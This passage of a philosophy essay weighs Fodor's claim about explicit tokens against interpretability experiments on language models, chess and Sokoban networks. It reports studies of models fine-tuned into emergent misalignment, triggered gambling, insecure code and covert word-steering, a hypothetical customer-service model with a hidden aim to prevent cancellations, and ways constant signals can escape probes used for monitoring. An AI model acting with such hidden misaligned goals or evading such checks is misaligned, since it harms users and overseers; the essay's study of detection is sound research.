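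Davies required a shared physical property, but Budding requires only that inputs with similar meanings produce nearby patterns of activation. She argues that the *embedding layer* ensures this because it converts words into lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists.

The editing experiments hardly test this weaker condition because, as Hase and colleagues note, the reworded prompts always keep the subject's exact name. The network might reach the right key by recognising the words "Eiffel Tower", much as Wendy recognises the sound *a*. The mechanism must still tolerate some variation, since the activations at "Tower" vary with the words before it, which is why ROME averages over many texts. A better test of Budding's condition would be to ask the edited model where the tallest structure at the 1889 World's Fair is. If it answered "Rome", the question's meaning,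 and not just the name, would have directed it to the mechanism.

A more serious problem with using edits as evidence for common factors is that an edit can create one. Lisa memorised every sentence of Evans's language separately. A surgeon could leave her hundred states alone and fit her with a hearing device that turns the sound *a* into *b*. She would then misunderstand all the sentences about John in the same way, just as Wendy would if the surgeon altered her one state for *a*. Lisa would now have a causal common factor only because the surgeon had installed it.

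An edit might do the same to a network. This is a realistic possibility because Hase and colleagues found that edits work in layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact. Budding mentions their finding as a reason for caution, and takes it to mean that tracing may not reliably locate the common factors. The finding seems to raise a more serious problem, because it weakens the inference from a successful edit to the claim that the unedited network had a common factor at all.

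Removing a stored fact would be better evidence of a common factor than inserting one. If researchers disabled a few weights and the model could no longer answer where the Eiffel Tower is, however the question was worded, but still answered other questions normally, they could not have created the common factor. This would be like the brain injury that takes away every sentence containing *a*.

Even if Budding is right, stored pairs of this kind are not counterexamples to Fodor's first clause, because they affect the answer by producing an activation.

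### From Dallas to Austin

Questions that take two steps are a better test of the first clause. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The task doesn't require the model to have an activation for Texas, since "Texas" occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. The model might take the obvious route of working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or its weights might take it straight from Dallas to Austin.

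Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for parts of the model. Its 30 million units, called *features*, more often correspond to one recognisable thing. In the substitute, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make the answer "Austin" more likely.

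They then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model gave the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged. Most importantly, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, which they had identified by running the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model now answered "Sacramento". Replacements that weren't American states needed a stronger intervention to change the answer.

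Someone who knew only that researchers had replaced Texas with California in the model's activations could predict the answer "Sacramento." The Texas activations are good candidates for an explicit token because they carry a content, researchers can change them separately, and the change has the effects we would expect from that content.

These activations are tokens of Texas, but not yet of the proposition that Dallas is in Texas. Chalmers warns against confusing the two. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, it might be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. In the Dallas example, the model treats Texas as the answer to "which state contains Dallas?", so we could say that the activations together represent that Dallas is in Texas. A dot inside a border on a map similarly represents that a city is in a state, without a symbol for "is in". Fodor's first clause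 allows tokens like this, as long as the relation between Dallas and Texas affects the processing and isn't only in the researchers' description.

The other fact, that Austin is the capital of Texas, is more awkward for Fodor. It never appears as a premise in the chain that the researchers describe. Texas and "capital" simply lead to Austin, as P leads to Q along a wire. Fodor could reply that this is recall, in which a standing state produces its token when Austin becomes active alongside Texas and "capital". He can accept this because he required only a disposition for idle beliefs. But he couldn't also insist that every fact behind an answer must first appear as a premise, because the model would then be a counterexample if the fact about Austin counts as one of its beliefs.

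Lindsey and colleagues also found that the two-step route "coexists alongside" a shortcut that bypasses the Texas step. The shortcut may not show that the fact that Dallas is in Texas can act without a token, because the model may simply have been trained on many texts that mention both Dallas and Austin. The fact would then help to explain why people write such texts, and so how the model came to have the shortcut, but the model wouldn't be using the fact when it answered. Dretske would call the fact part of a structuring cause.

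To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could train the model to treat Dallas as a city in Oklahoma, using texts that never mention a capital. The two-step route should then lead to Oklahoma City. If the shortcut only links two names, it should still favour Austin. But if the shortcut also came to favour Oklahoma City, and no activation for Oklahoma was responsible, a fact would have its proper consequences without a token. That would be a much better counterexample than the chess program or Network A.

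The Dallas study is strong evidence about one prompt, but the researchers say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They chose their examples from the successes, and the substitute model doesn't perfectly match the original. They also consider changes in the model's answers more trustworthy than changes in its other features, because their way of intervening guarantees some of the feature changes.

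### Combining facts learned separately

Tests that use ordinary facts about cities can't rule out shortcuts, since nobody knows everything the model has read. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans avoided this problem in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2025) by training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. A model might learn from one document who a fictional man's wife is, and from another where she was born. No document gives the wife's birthplace without naming her, so the model has to combine the two facts.

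The models could combine two invented facts when they wrote out the intermediate step, but not when they had to answer at once. They could still answer at once when only one fact was invented and the other came from their original training.

When the wife's name is written out, the model has a token of it from the first layer onwards. Without the written step, the model has to produce that token internally, early enough for later layers to look up her birthplace. One possible explanation for the failures is that the name becomes available only after the layers that hold the birthplace have run.

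The contrast fits Fodor's view well. If facts in the weights could combine without tokens, it would be hard to explain why writing down the intermediate name matters so much. But this is only indirect evidence. Balesni and his colleagues warn that the failures may come from the artificial way researchers teach models such facts. The successes with familiar facts also show that models don't always need to write the step down.

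### Swapping a spider for an ant

Researchers at Anthropic have since tested intermediate steps on a larger scale. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a method called the *Jacobian lens*, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the paper to general readers. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens identifies a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. It finds this direction by measuring how a slight change in a middle layer would affect the final layer and averaging the result over a thousand texts. The averaging is meant to pick out a general readiness to use a word rather than what the model is about to say in one particular text.

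One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped "spider" for "ant" in the model's internal states. For example, a state with 5 units of the spider direction and none of the ant direction ends up with 5 units of ant and none of spider, and the rest of the state stays the same. The swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

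They repeated this with 50 two-step questions. After the swap, the model's first choice was the answer that matched the new intermediate in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap might change the answer directly, if the spider direction already contains some "8" and the ant direction some "6", so the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate with swaps of the answer itself. Swapping the intermediate took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth, which suggests that the model used the intermediate before it had worked out the answer.

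A further experiment tested whether one activation can serve several purposes. The researchers gave the model prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, and made the same swap in its activations each time, from France to China. The model then gave the answers for China. Wendy's state for *a* can only help her to understand sentences, whereas this one change altered the answers to questions that draw on different pieces of knowledge. We should expect this result, according to the argument from flexibility, if the model has a stored item that its other parts can read.

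Only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, and they tended to fail where the lens had shown only a weak trace of the original concept. *J-Space*, an article on the AI company Hugging Face's site, reproduces a small example on an open model. This is some evidence that the method works outside Anthropic's models, but it doesn't show that the success rates would be similar.

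### Contents that researchers can read but the model doesn't use

Long before the Jacobian lens, researchers looked for contents with *probes*. A probe is a simple program trained to predict something from a network's activations, such as whether a text is in Spanish. If it succeeds, the activations vary with the language of the text, but the network may not use them to keep track of the language. Similarly, a mechanic can tell from a warm bonnet that someone has just driven a car, although the warmth didn't move it. Meng and colleagues list this weakness of probes, noting that their results can be unconnected with what the network does.

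Anthropic's researchers gave their own model passages in Spanish and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on the language (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all four tasks. When the researchers swapped the "Spanish" representation for "French", the model said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence.

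A probe would have found "Spanish" in every case, but only the intervention showed that the model used this activation for some tasks and not others.

Interventions can also test which parts of an activation affect the answer. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a representation of each intermediate without using the lens, by averaging the model's states over prompts that hinted at it in different ways. Directions from the lens accounted for only 10–15 per cent of this representation's variance. Swapping that part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for swapping the remainder. When the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the lens directions, swapping it succeeded in only 6 per cent of cases. So most of what a researcher could read as "China" in the model's states did little to help the model draw conclusions about China.

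The fact that a passage is in Spanish clearly affects how the model continues it, even though the activation that the lens reads as "Spanish" isn't responsible. Fodor could deny that this is a content acting without a token, because the researchers replaced only one activation and left the Spanish words of the passage in place. Other activations may have carried the language, or the model may have executed a rule that makes Spanish words likely after Spanish words. Neither would be a belief acting without a token, because the model wouldn't be using the information as a premise.

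A similar experiment used passages with lines of a fixed width. To continue such a passage, the model has to be sensitive to line length so that it breaks lines in roughly the right place. The lens showed no numbers while the model did this, and swapping lengths in the forties for lengths in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Numbers also appeared when they asked what letter the number began with, and the swap changed the answer from F to S.

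Some activation may still carry the length while the model is breaking lines. The lens finds only contents that correspond to single words or word-parts in the model's vocabulary, and the researchers think it captures even these incompletely. They also say the model has the same information in all the tasks. So a defender of Horgan and Tienson couldn't use the line-breaking task as a case of content that acts from the weights alone.

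A successful intervention is better evidence than a failed one. If the model names Hugo after the swap, the activation for the language must be able to affect its choice of author. If the model keeps writing Spanish, it didn't need that activation for the task, but it may have needed another. Even a successful swap doesn't prove that the activation is necessary. Swapping France for China can change the capital that the model recalls, yet the researchers class one-step recall among the tasks that a model can do without the directions that the lens identifies.

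## Experiments on plans and dispositions trained into networks

The activations for Texas and the spider carried facts that a model needed for its answer. But Fodor's claim covers desires as well as beliefs, and it is harder to say where a network would store anything like a desire. Engineers can train a language model to prefer risky bets without telling it that it prefers them. A chess network can come to play cautiously although nobody taught it caution. In both cases, something inside the network guides its behavior, but it may or may not represent the desire that an observer would attribute to the network.

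### Three hypotheses about a taste for risk

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* language models, which means they took trained models and trained them further on a narrow set of examples. In one set, the model chose between a risky option and a safe one, such as an even chance of a large reward and a smaller guaranteed reward. The right answer was always the gamble, but no example labelled it as risky. The models learned to gamble. When the researchers asked the models how they approached such choices, they described themselves as risk-seeking, though no example had taught them to say so.

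There are at least three hypotheses about what the fine-tuning put into the model:

- **Execution only.** The weights take the model from a pair of options to the risky one, and no activation carries anything like *take the risk*. Researchers could then remove the preference by changing weights, but they would find no single activation that controls it across different kinds of choice. It would also be puzzling that the model describes itself correctly.
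- **A token when relevant.** The weights produce an activation that carries the preference when a choice involves risk. This activation should be missing while the model reads about a sea battle. Removing it should stop the model from gambling, and adding it to the original model should make that model gamble.
- **A constant signal.** The weights add the same pattern to the activations whatever the input is. The pattern should turn up in the sea battle too, and one fixed list of numbers should be able to replace the whole fine-tuning.

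A constant signal is hard to classify as part of the weights or part of the activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers to a layer's output has the same effect as changing the layer's biases, which count as weights. But the signal is also present among the activations on every pass, where later layers can respond to it. To decide whether it is a token, we therefore have to ask what the later layers do with it, since its location doesn't settle the question.

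### One vector in place of the fine-tuning

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and looked inside. They used *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In the simplest version, with rank one, a layer that used to turn its input x into Wx now produces

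Wx + (a·x)b

where a and b are two lists of numbers that training sets. Such an adapter can only add more or less of b, and a·x determines how much. ROME's edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome has the same form, with a picking out the tower and b supplying the change.

Wang and colleagues attached a rank-64 adapter to a single layer, so it could have added 64 independent patterns to that layer's output. They subtracted the layer's normal output from its output with the adapter at 20 positions in a training example about lotteries and 20 in an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet before Trafalgar. Nearly all of the 40 differences lay along the same line.

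The constant-signal hypothesis predicts this result, but the comparison ignores the strength and sign of the added pattern, so the amount added could still depend on the input. A second experiment partly addresses this gap. The researchers discarded the adapter and trained a single vector, a list of numbers of fixed size, which they added at the last position before the answer. With this vector, the model described its attitude to risk at least as well as the fine-tuned model had.

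Wang and colleagues also checked which words the added pattern made more likely. For a model trained to choose safely, the top ten included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering", and words for reducing in Chinese, Kannada and Russian, along with the unrelated "clarinet". They suggest that the original model already had a general representation of risk or caution, which many of its parts could use, and that fine-tuning pushed the activations towards it. If they are right, the parts that choose between lotteries and the parts that describe the model respond to the same signal. That would explain the unprompted self-descriptions, and would make the signal more like a stored item than the wire from P to Q.

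Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended the test to two more of Betley's tasks. In one, models learn to write insecure code, and in the other they learn to get the user to say a particular word, such as "ring", without saying it themselves. With a rank-one adapter on one layer, models described themselves correctly in 85 per cent of answers about code, compared with 82 per cent with a rank-32 adapter on every layer. The rank-one adapter did somewhat worse on the word game, with 66 against 72 per cent for "ring" and 56 against 68 per cent for "spring". A rank-one adapter can add only one pattern by design, so the finding is that one pattern was nearly enough to produce the self-descriptions that the larger adapter did.

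The vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated. Adding either one to a model produced the relevant self-description in only 10 to 22 per cent of answers about the other topic. So each vector carried something specific to its topic, and the fine-tuning hadn't switched on a general capacity for self-knowledge.

Conditional behaviour should be treated with caution as evidence of a token. Wang and colleagues also trained models to gamble only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. A vector that was always present produced this behaviour almost perfectly, even though the behaviour seems to call for a token that comes and goes. Their preliminary evidence suggests that the vector changes what the model attends to at the last word of the prompt. If the trigger is there, attention picks up something from it that favours risk; otherwise there is nothing to pick up. These models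 could not report that they had a trigger, whether they were trained with a vector or an adapter, though Betley and colleagues had more success getting such reports from other models. In Gemma, at least, *gamble if the trigger is present* looks like a rule that the model executes.

### A proposition or a trait

If the vector for risk is a token of something, it might mean *I should take risks*, which is a proposition about the model. It might also mean only *risk*, or stand for a trait such as recklessness.

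Some of the questions that researchers ask can't separate these readings. For example, they ask the model to say in one word whether it prefers risk or safety. A vector that made the word "risk" more likely would produce the right answer even if it had nothing to do with the model in particular. Similarly, in the word game, researchers ask the model to define the word it wants the user to say, and a push towards the idea of a ring would be enough to produce a definition of a ring. A better test would be to ask the same model what its cautious aunt would choose. There would be some reason to include "I" in the content if the model said that she would take the sure reward while it would gamble, but none if it said that she would gamble too.

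The trait reading also fits how the vector works. A glass of whisky can make someone bet more, and she may truthfully say she feels reckless, but the whisky hasn't given her the thought that she should take risks. The vector is more closely related to a content than whisky is, since it seems to act through a representation the model already uses for caution. But *recklessness* explains its effects about as well as *I should take risks* does. Schwitzgebel compared attitudes with traits like boldness, for which nobody expects to find a token. The fine-tuned model may have something close to a token of boldness without having any attitude of the kind Fodor's first clause covers.

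*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports a related reading of a different activation. This feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and also to prompts meant to change which character a model thinks it is playing. The researchers call it a "toxic persona" because they think it represents a simulated character with consistent traits rather than a single trait. A character isn't a proposition either. If an activation determines which character the later layers simulate, much of what this character seems to want could come from weights that produce the way such people usually talk, without a tokened representation of each desire.

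Even finding a represented proposition wouldn't be enough to establish an intention, because, as Chalmers points out, the same content could be a goal, a belief or a supposition, with very different results. A model with an active token of *the bank loses its money* might be aiming for this outcome, expecting it, or working out what would follow from it.

Some evidence suggests that models can know more about their dispositions than a trait word would tell them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned two OpenAI models to choose between options using a randomly generated weight for each attribute. The models could report these weights accurately without seeing their own choices. A trait word like "bold" can't convey that one attribute counts twice as much as another. The same paper cites Wang's result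 as a sign that models' knowledge of their tendencies comes partly from an introspective mechanism.

Outside such experiments, self-descriptions are much less accurate. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured nine kinds of behaviour in 12 models, such as how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects, and asked the models to predict their own rates. The correlation between predictions and behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions, but their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour just as well (0.28). Models' self-descriptions therefore seem to rely mostly on a theory of AI assistants. This is compatible with Betley's results, which concern a tendency that researchers had just trained into a model. But it suggests that most of a model's tendencies have no token that its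 self-descriptions can draw on. Those tendencies could still have tokens that only other processes use, as with the people who judged letter strings correctly but couldn't state the rules.

### Directions behind emergent misalignment

Models fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, often start to give harmful answers on unrelated topics too, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. We would expect such broad effects if the model stored an item that many of its parts could use, so several groups have looked for one.

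The usual method is to subtract a model's average activations over harmless answers from its average over harmful ones. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) computed this direction in three small models they had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They then ranked the attention heads, the units within a layer that move information between words, by how far each pushed the original model in that direction. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models.

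Haseeb and Tahir next replaced the output of each model's top five heads with what the original model would have produced. Harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent in the finance model and from 41.7 to 11.1 per cent in the sports model, but only from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent in the medical model. Replacing random sets of heads from the same layers made little difference. The final test used only nine prompts. They also warn that their direction may reflect the content or style of the answers as well as their harmfulness.

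The intervention shows that particular parts of these models matter for the disposition, but not whether those parts send the same signal on every prompt. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this by comparing how fine-tuning shifted activations on the training prompts and on the evaluation prompts. The shifts were moderately to highly similar. A strictly constant signal would have produced identical shifts, and a token reserved for the training topic would have produced little similarity, so these models seem to fall between the two cases.

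A single direction may also be too simple an explanation. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that adding a vector can make an ordinary model misaligned, and that most of the effect comes from a few directions, though the model became more misaligned as the researchers kept more of them. In one model, adding the vector in later layers had almost no effect, as we would expect if the signal works through the processing that follows it.

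In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models to be misaligned and then aligned again, tracking both their behaviour and the internal signs of misalignment. Changes inside the fine-tuned weights that earlier work had linked to misalignment didn't consistently match how the models behaved. Models had also seemed to recover very quickly with a little good training, but this largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for answer length. A direction found in one or two models is therefore weak evidence for a general token of bad intent.

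### Moves that haven't happened yet

Plans are better candidates than tastes for being explicitly tokened, because a plan has parts that are about definite things. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally uses a neural network to guide a search through possible continuations. The network also plays well without the search, choosing a move in a single forward pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network considers later moves when it plays this way.

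In one of the chess positions tested, White can win only by moving a knight to the square g6, where a pawn takes it. White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A player might find the knight move by foreseeing the rook move, or she might have a feel for such positions. The network could likewise have learned many patterns that involve no future moves.

The network is a transformer that treats the 64 squares of the board as a language model treats words, so each square has its own activations. The researchers collected 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network didn't. For each, they made a slightly altered position in which the winning move no longer worked, and copied activations from the altered position into the normal run, one square at a time. In the middle layers, copying the activations of the square the player would move to on the turn after this one (h4 in the example) reduced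 the chance of the right move, with an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the square the first piece moves to, the most influential other square had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 per cent.

They also found an attention head that often carries information from the later square back to the earlier one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one link to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention values, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. A simple probe could read the player's next move from the activations with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

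So an activation at h4 seems to represent something like *then the rook comes here*, and the network uses it to choose the knight move. This is Fodor's solution to the puzzle about beliefs and absent things, though nobody designed the network to fit it.

Jenner and colleagues examined one line of play at a time, in puzzles selected to need looking ahead. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of the fifth and seventh moves of a sequence, counting both players' moves, though the seventh seemed to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. In positions with two good continuations, disturbing the squares of one often made the network switch to the other, which suggests that it had represented both. The effects depended heavily on the type of position, and in some types he found little sign that the later moves mattered.

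### A trained relative of Dennett's program

The Leela network seems to have tokens of possible positions, as Fodor said Dennett's chess program must. It also has a bad habit, much like that program's habit of getting its queen out early.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a way to identify which move the network would play if it stopped after a given layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of them, and in 68.3 per cent the network chose a quiet move instead. Someone watching it play could fairly say, "It thinks it should play safe."

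The network still looked ahead on the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's experiments on them, they got similar results, with somewhat smaller effects. The network represented the later moves, and these representations still raised the winning move's probability. But the last layers increasingly favoured moves that kept the player's own king safe and reduced the opponent's threats. In 63.4 per cent of cases the winning move still ranked first just before the last feed-forward module, so that module accounts for much of the change.

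To test whether the preference for safety was responsible, the researchers shifted the activations in a direction that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, it solved 519 more than before and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

The researchers chose the direction by calculating which change in the activations would most shift the final choice of moves away from safety. A direction chosen this way should affect the choice whether or not the network itself uses it to represent a preference, so the effect doesn't show that they found and suppressed a token of *play safe*. Sandmann and colleagues say that they can't yet describe how the network implements its caution, and their results are compatible with a rule that the last layers merely execute.

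The network also estimates each player's chance of winning from a position, and these estimates suggest that its caution isn't a belief about which moves are good. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network estimated that the player had a better chance after the winning move than after the move it chose. If it believed that safe moves were better in these positions, that belief should have affected its estimates too. Like an executed rule, the caution affects the choice of move but not the estimates, even though both bear on which moves are good.

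The network wasn't directly trained to be cautious either. It learns to match the results of Leela's search, and when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1 per cent of the weight on average. They think the caution is sensible in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where it does harm. Leela is therefore most like the version of CHESS whose designer wanted to keep the queen at home but accidentally built a program that did the opposite.

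### Plans on the squares of a puzzle

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its moves would do. The network keeps 32 activations for every square of the grid in each of its three layers and updates them several times before each move.

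The researchers trained probes to read from a square's activations the direction from which the player will next step onto the square and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows, the probes' predictions often formed connected paths from the boxes to the targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a path that led nowhere. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate.

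To test whether the network acts on these paths, they designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then added the pattern for *never* to the squares of the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they made these changes in the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8 per cent of levels, compared with 27.8 per cent when they added random patterns of similar size. In levels where a box had two possible routes, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent. Changes in the first layer were less reliable, working in 56.2 per cent of the box levels, compared with 31.5 per cent for random patterns.

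This is a strong case for explicit tokens of a plan. The researchers changed the content square by square, and the network solved the level as the new content described.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, searched the weights of a closely related network for the rules that produce the plan. They first found that many single activations have a plain meaning, such as *a box will be pushed right from here*. Of the network's 96 sets of activations, 59 hold parts of paths. Stopping these 59 from carrying information from one step to the next cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percentage points, and doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5.

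Small tables of weights, the same for every square, connect these activations. One table roughly copies a *push right* mark from a square to the next square on its right. Another marks a turn. Walls produce negative values, which the same tables pass back along the path. This erases the last few steps so that another route can take over.

The weights thus embody the fact that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right. No activation is known to carry that fact in general form, and the network needs only the particular marks. The network has explicit data and a built-in program, as Fodor said a machine might. When the researchers altered the program directly by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

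They found a disposition in the same place. The weights that continue a path in a straight line are larger than the ones that make it turn, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go straight. An observer could call this a preference for straight lines, and it is a very clear example of an executed preference.

The network probably has tokens for its plan but executes its goal, getting the boxes onto the targets, without a token for it. Some activations mark where the targets are, and the weights start paths from those squares. None of the labels that Taufeeque and colleagues gave to the activations means anything like *get the boxes onto the targets*, although they couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 sets. The network doesn't seem to need such a token, since it plays one game and never has to weigh this goal against another.

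### Taking the weights apart

Taufeeque and colleagues could read the rules in the weights because they already knew what the activations on either side meant. Usually nobody knows this, and one set of weights serves many purposes at once, as in Ramsey's Network A. Researchers have recently tried to split weights into separate mechanisms without knowing in advance what the mechanisms do.

Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed one method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which writes all of a network's weights as a sum of components that may each extend over several layers. Training aims for components that add up to the original weights and are each as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input. If a network both forecasts rain and adds numbers, an ideal decomposition would give one component for each task, and removing the addition component would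 leave every forecast unchanged.

The method recovered the right mechanisms in several very small networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, but it required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Later that year, Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey introduced a version that needs less computation in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. It splits each table of weights into rank-one pieces, the same form as the simplest LoRA adapter, and learns to predict how much each piece matters for a given input. It then checks these predictions by removing random amounts of the pieces it predicted would not matter. They tested it on somewhat larger networks, though these were still tiny compared with a language model.

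If these methods work on larger networks, researchers will be able to test directly for Davies's causal common factors. A taste for risk that the weights implement without explicitly representing it might appear as one component that the model needs for all choices involving risk and no others, or as many components that each handle one kind of bet, like Lisa's separate memories of a hundred sentences.

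A decomposition wouldn't show what a component means, or whether it means anything. Ramsey could still say that it is like a firing pin. A constant signal would also be hard to recognise, because the model would need the component on every input, along with whatever else it always needs.

### Where to look for a goal

Chalmers proposes *thought logging*, a long-term project to record all the relevant propositional attitudes of an AI system over time. He thinks this matters for safety because people need to know what the system is aiming at. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) expresses a similar hope, that identifying a network's goal directly would let people notice and correct a network that had learned the wrong one.

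A log made from activations could in principle reveal any goal that has a token. Suppose a model that answers customers' letters had an activation meaning *keep her from cancelling* whenever it decided what to write. Researchers could look for that activation, replace it, and see whether the replies changed. If the model only tended to write replies that discourage cancelling, without tokening that goal, they would find no such activation. To detect the tendency, they would have to analyze the weights or study a large number of replies.

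A constant signal could also escape notice, even though it is an activation. Probes work by comparing inputs where something is present with inputs where it is absent, and a signal that is always present provides no contrast. Wang and colleagues found theirs because they could compare the fine-tuned model with the original. If a model acquired a tendency during its initial training, there is no original model to compare it with, though copies saved earlier in training might serve.

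Finding a tokened plan in a network doesn't guarantee that the network will act on it. The chess network's middle layers often contained a plan to sacrifice a piece shortly before the network played a quiet move instead.

The argument from flexibility offers some reassurance, because it suggests that the goals people have most reason to worry about may also be the ones that can be found in a model's activations. A model that merely has a habit of discouraging cancellations should keep using the phrases that worked in training. If a model instead finds unfamiliar ways to keep the customer, and drops each one when new information shows it won't work, then something in it is probably combining the goal with that information, which explicit tokens are useful for. No experiment has yet tested this prediction on a large model. Showing that a model behaves badly across many topics wouldn't be enough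 to test it, because emergent misalignment also spreads over many topics and may still come from something more like a character than a goal.
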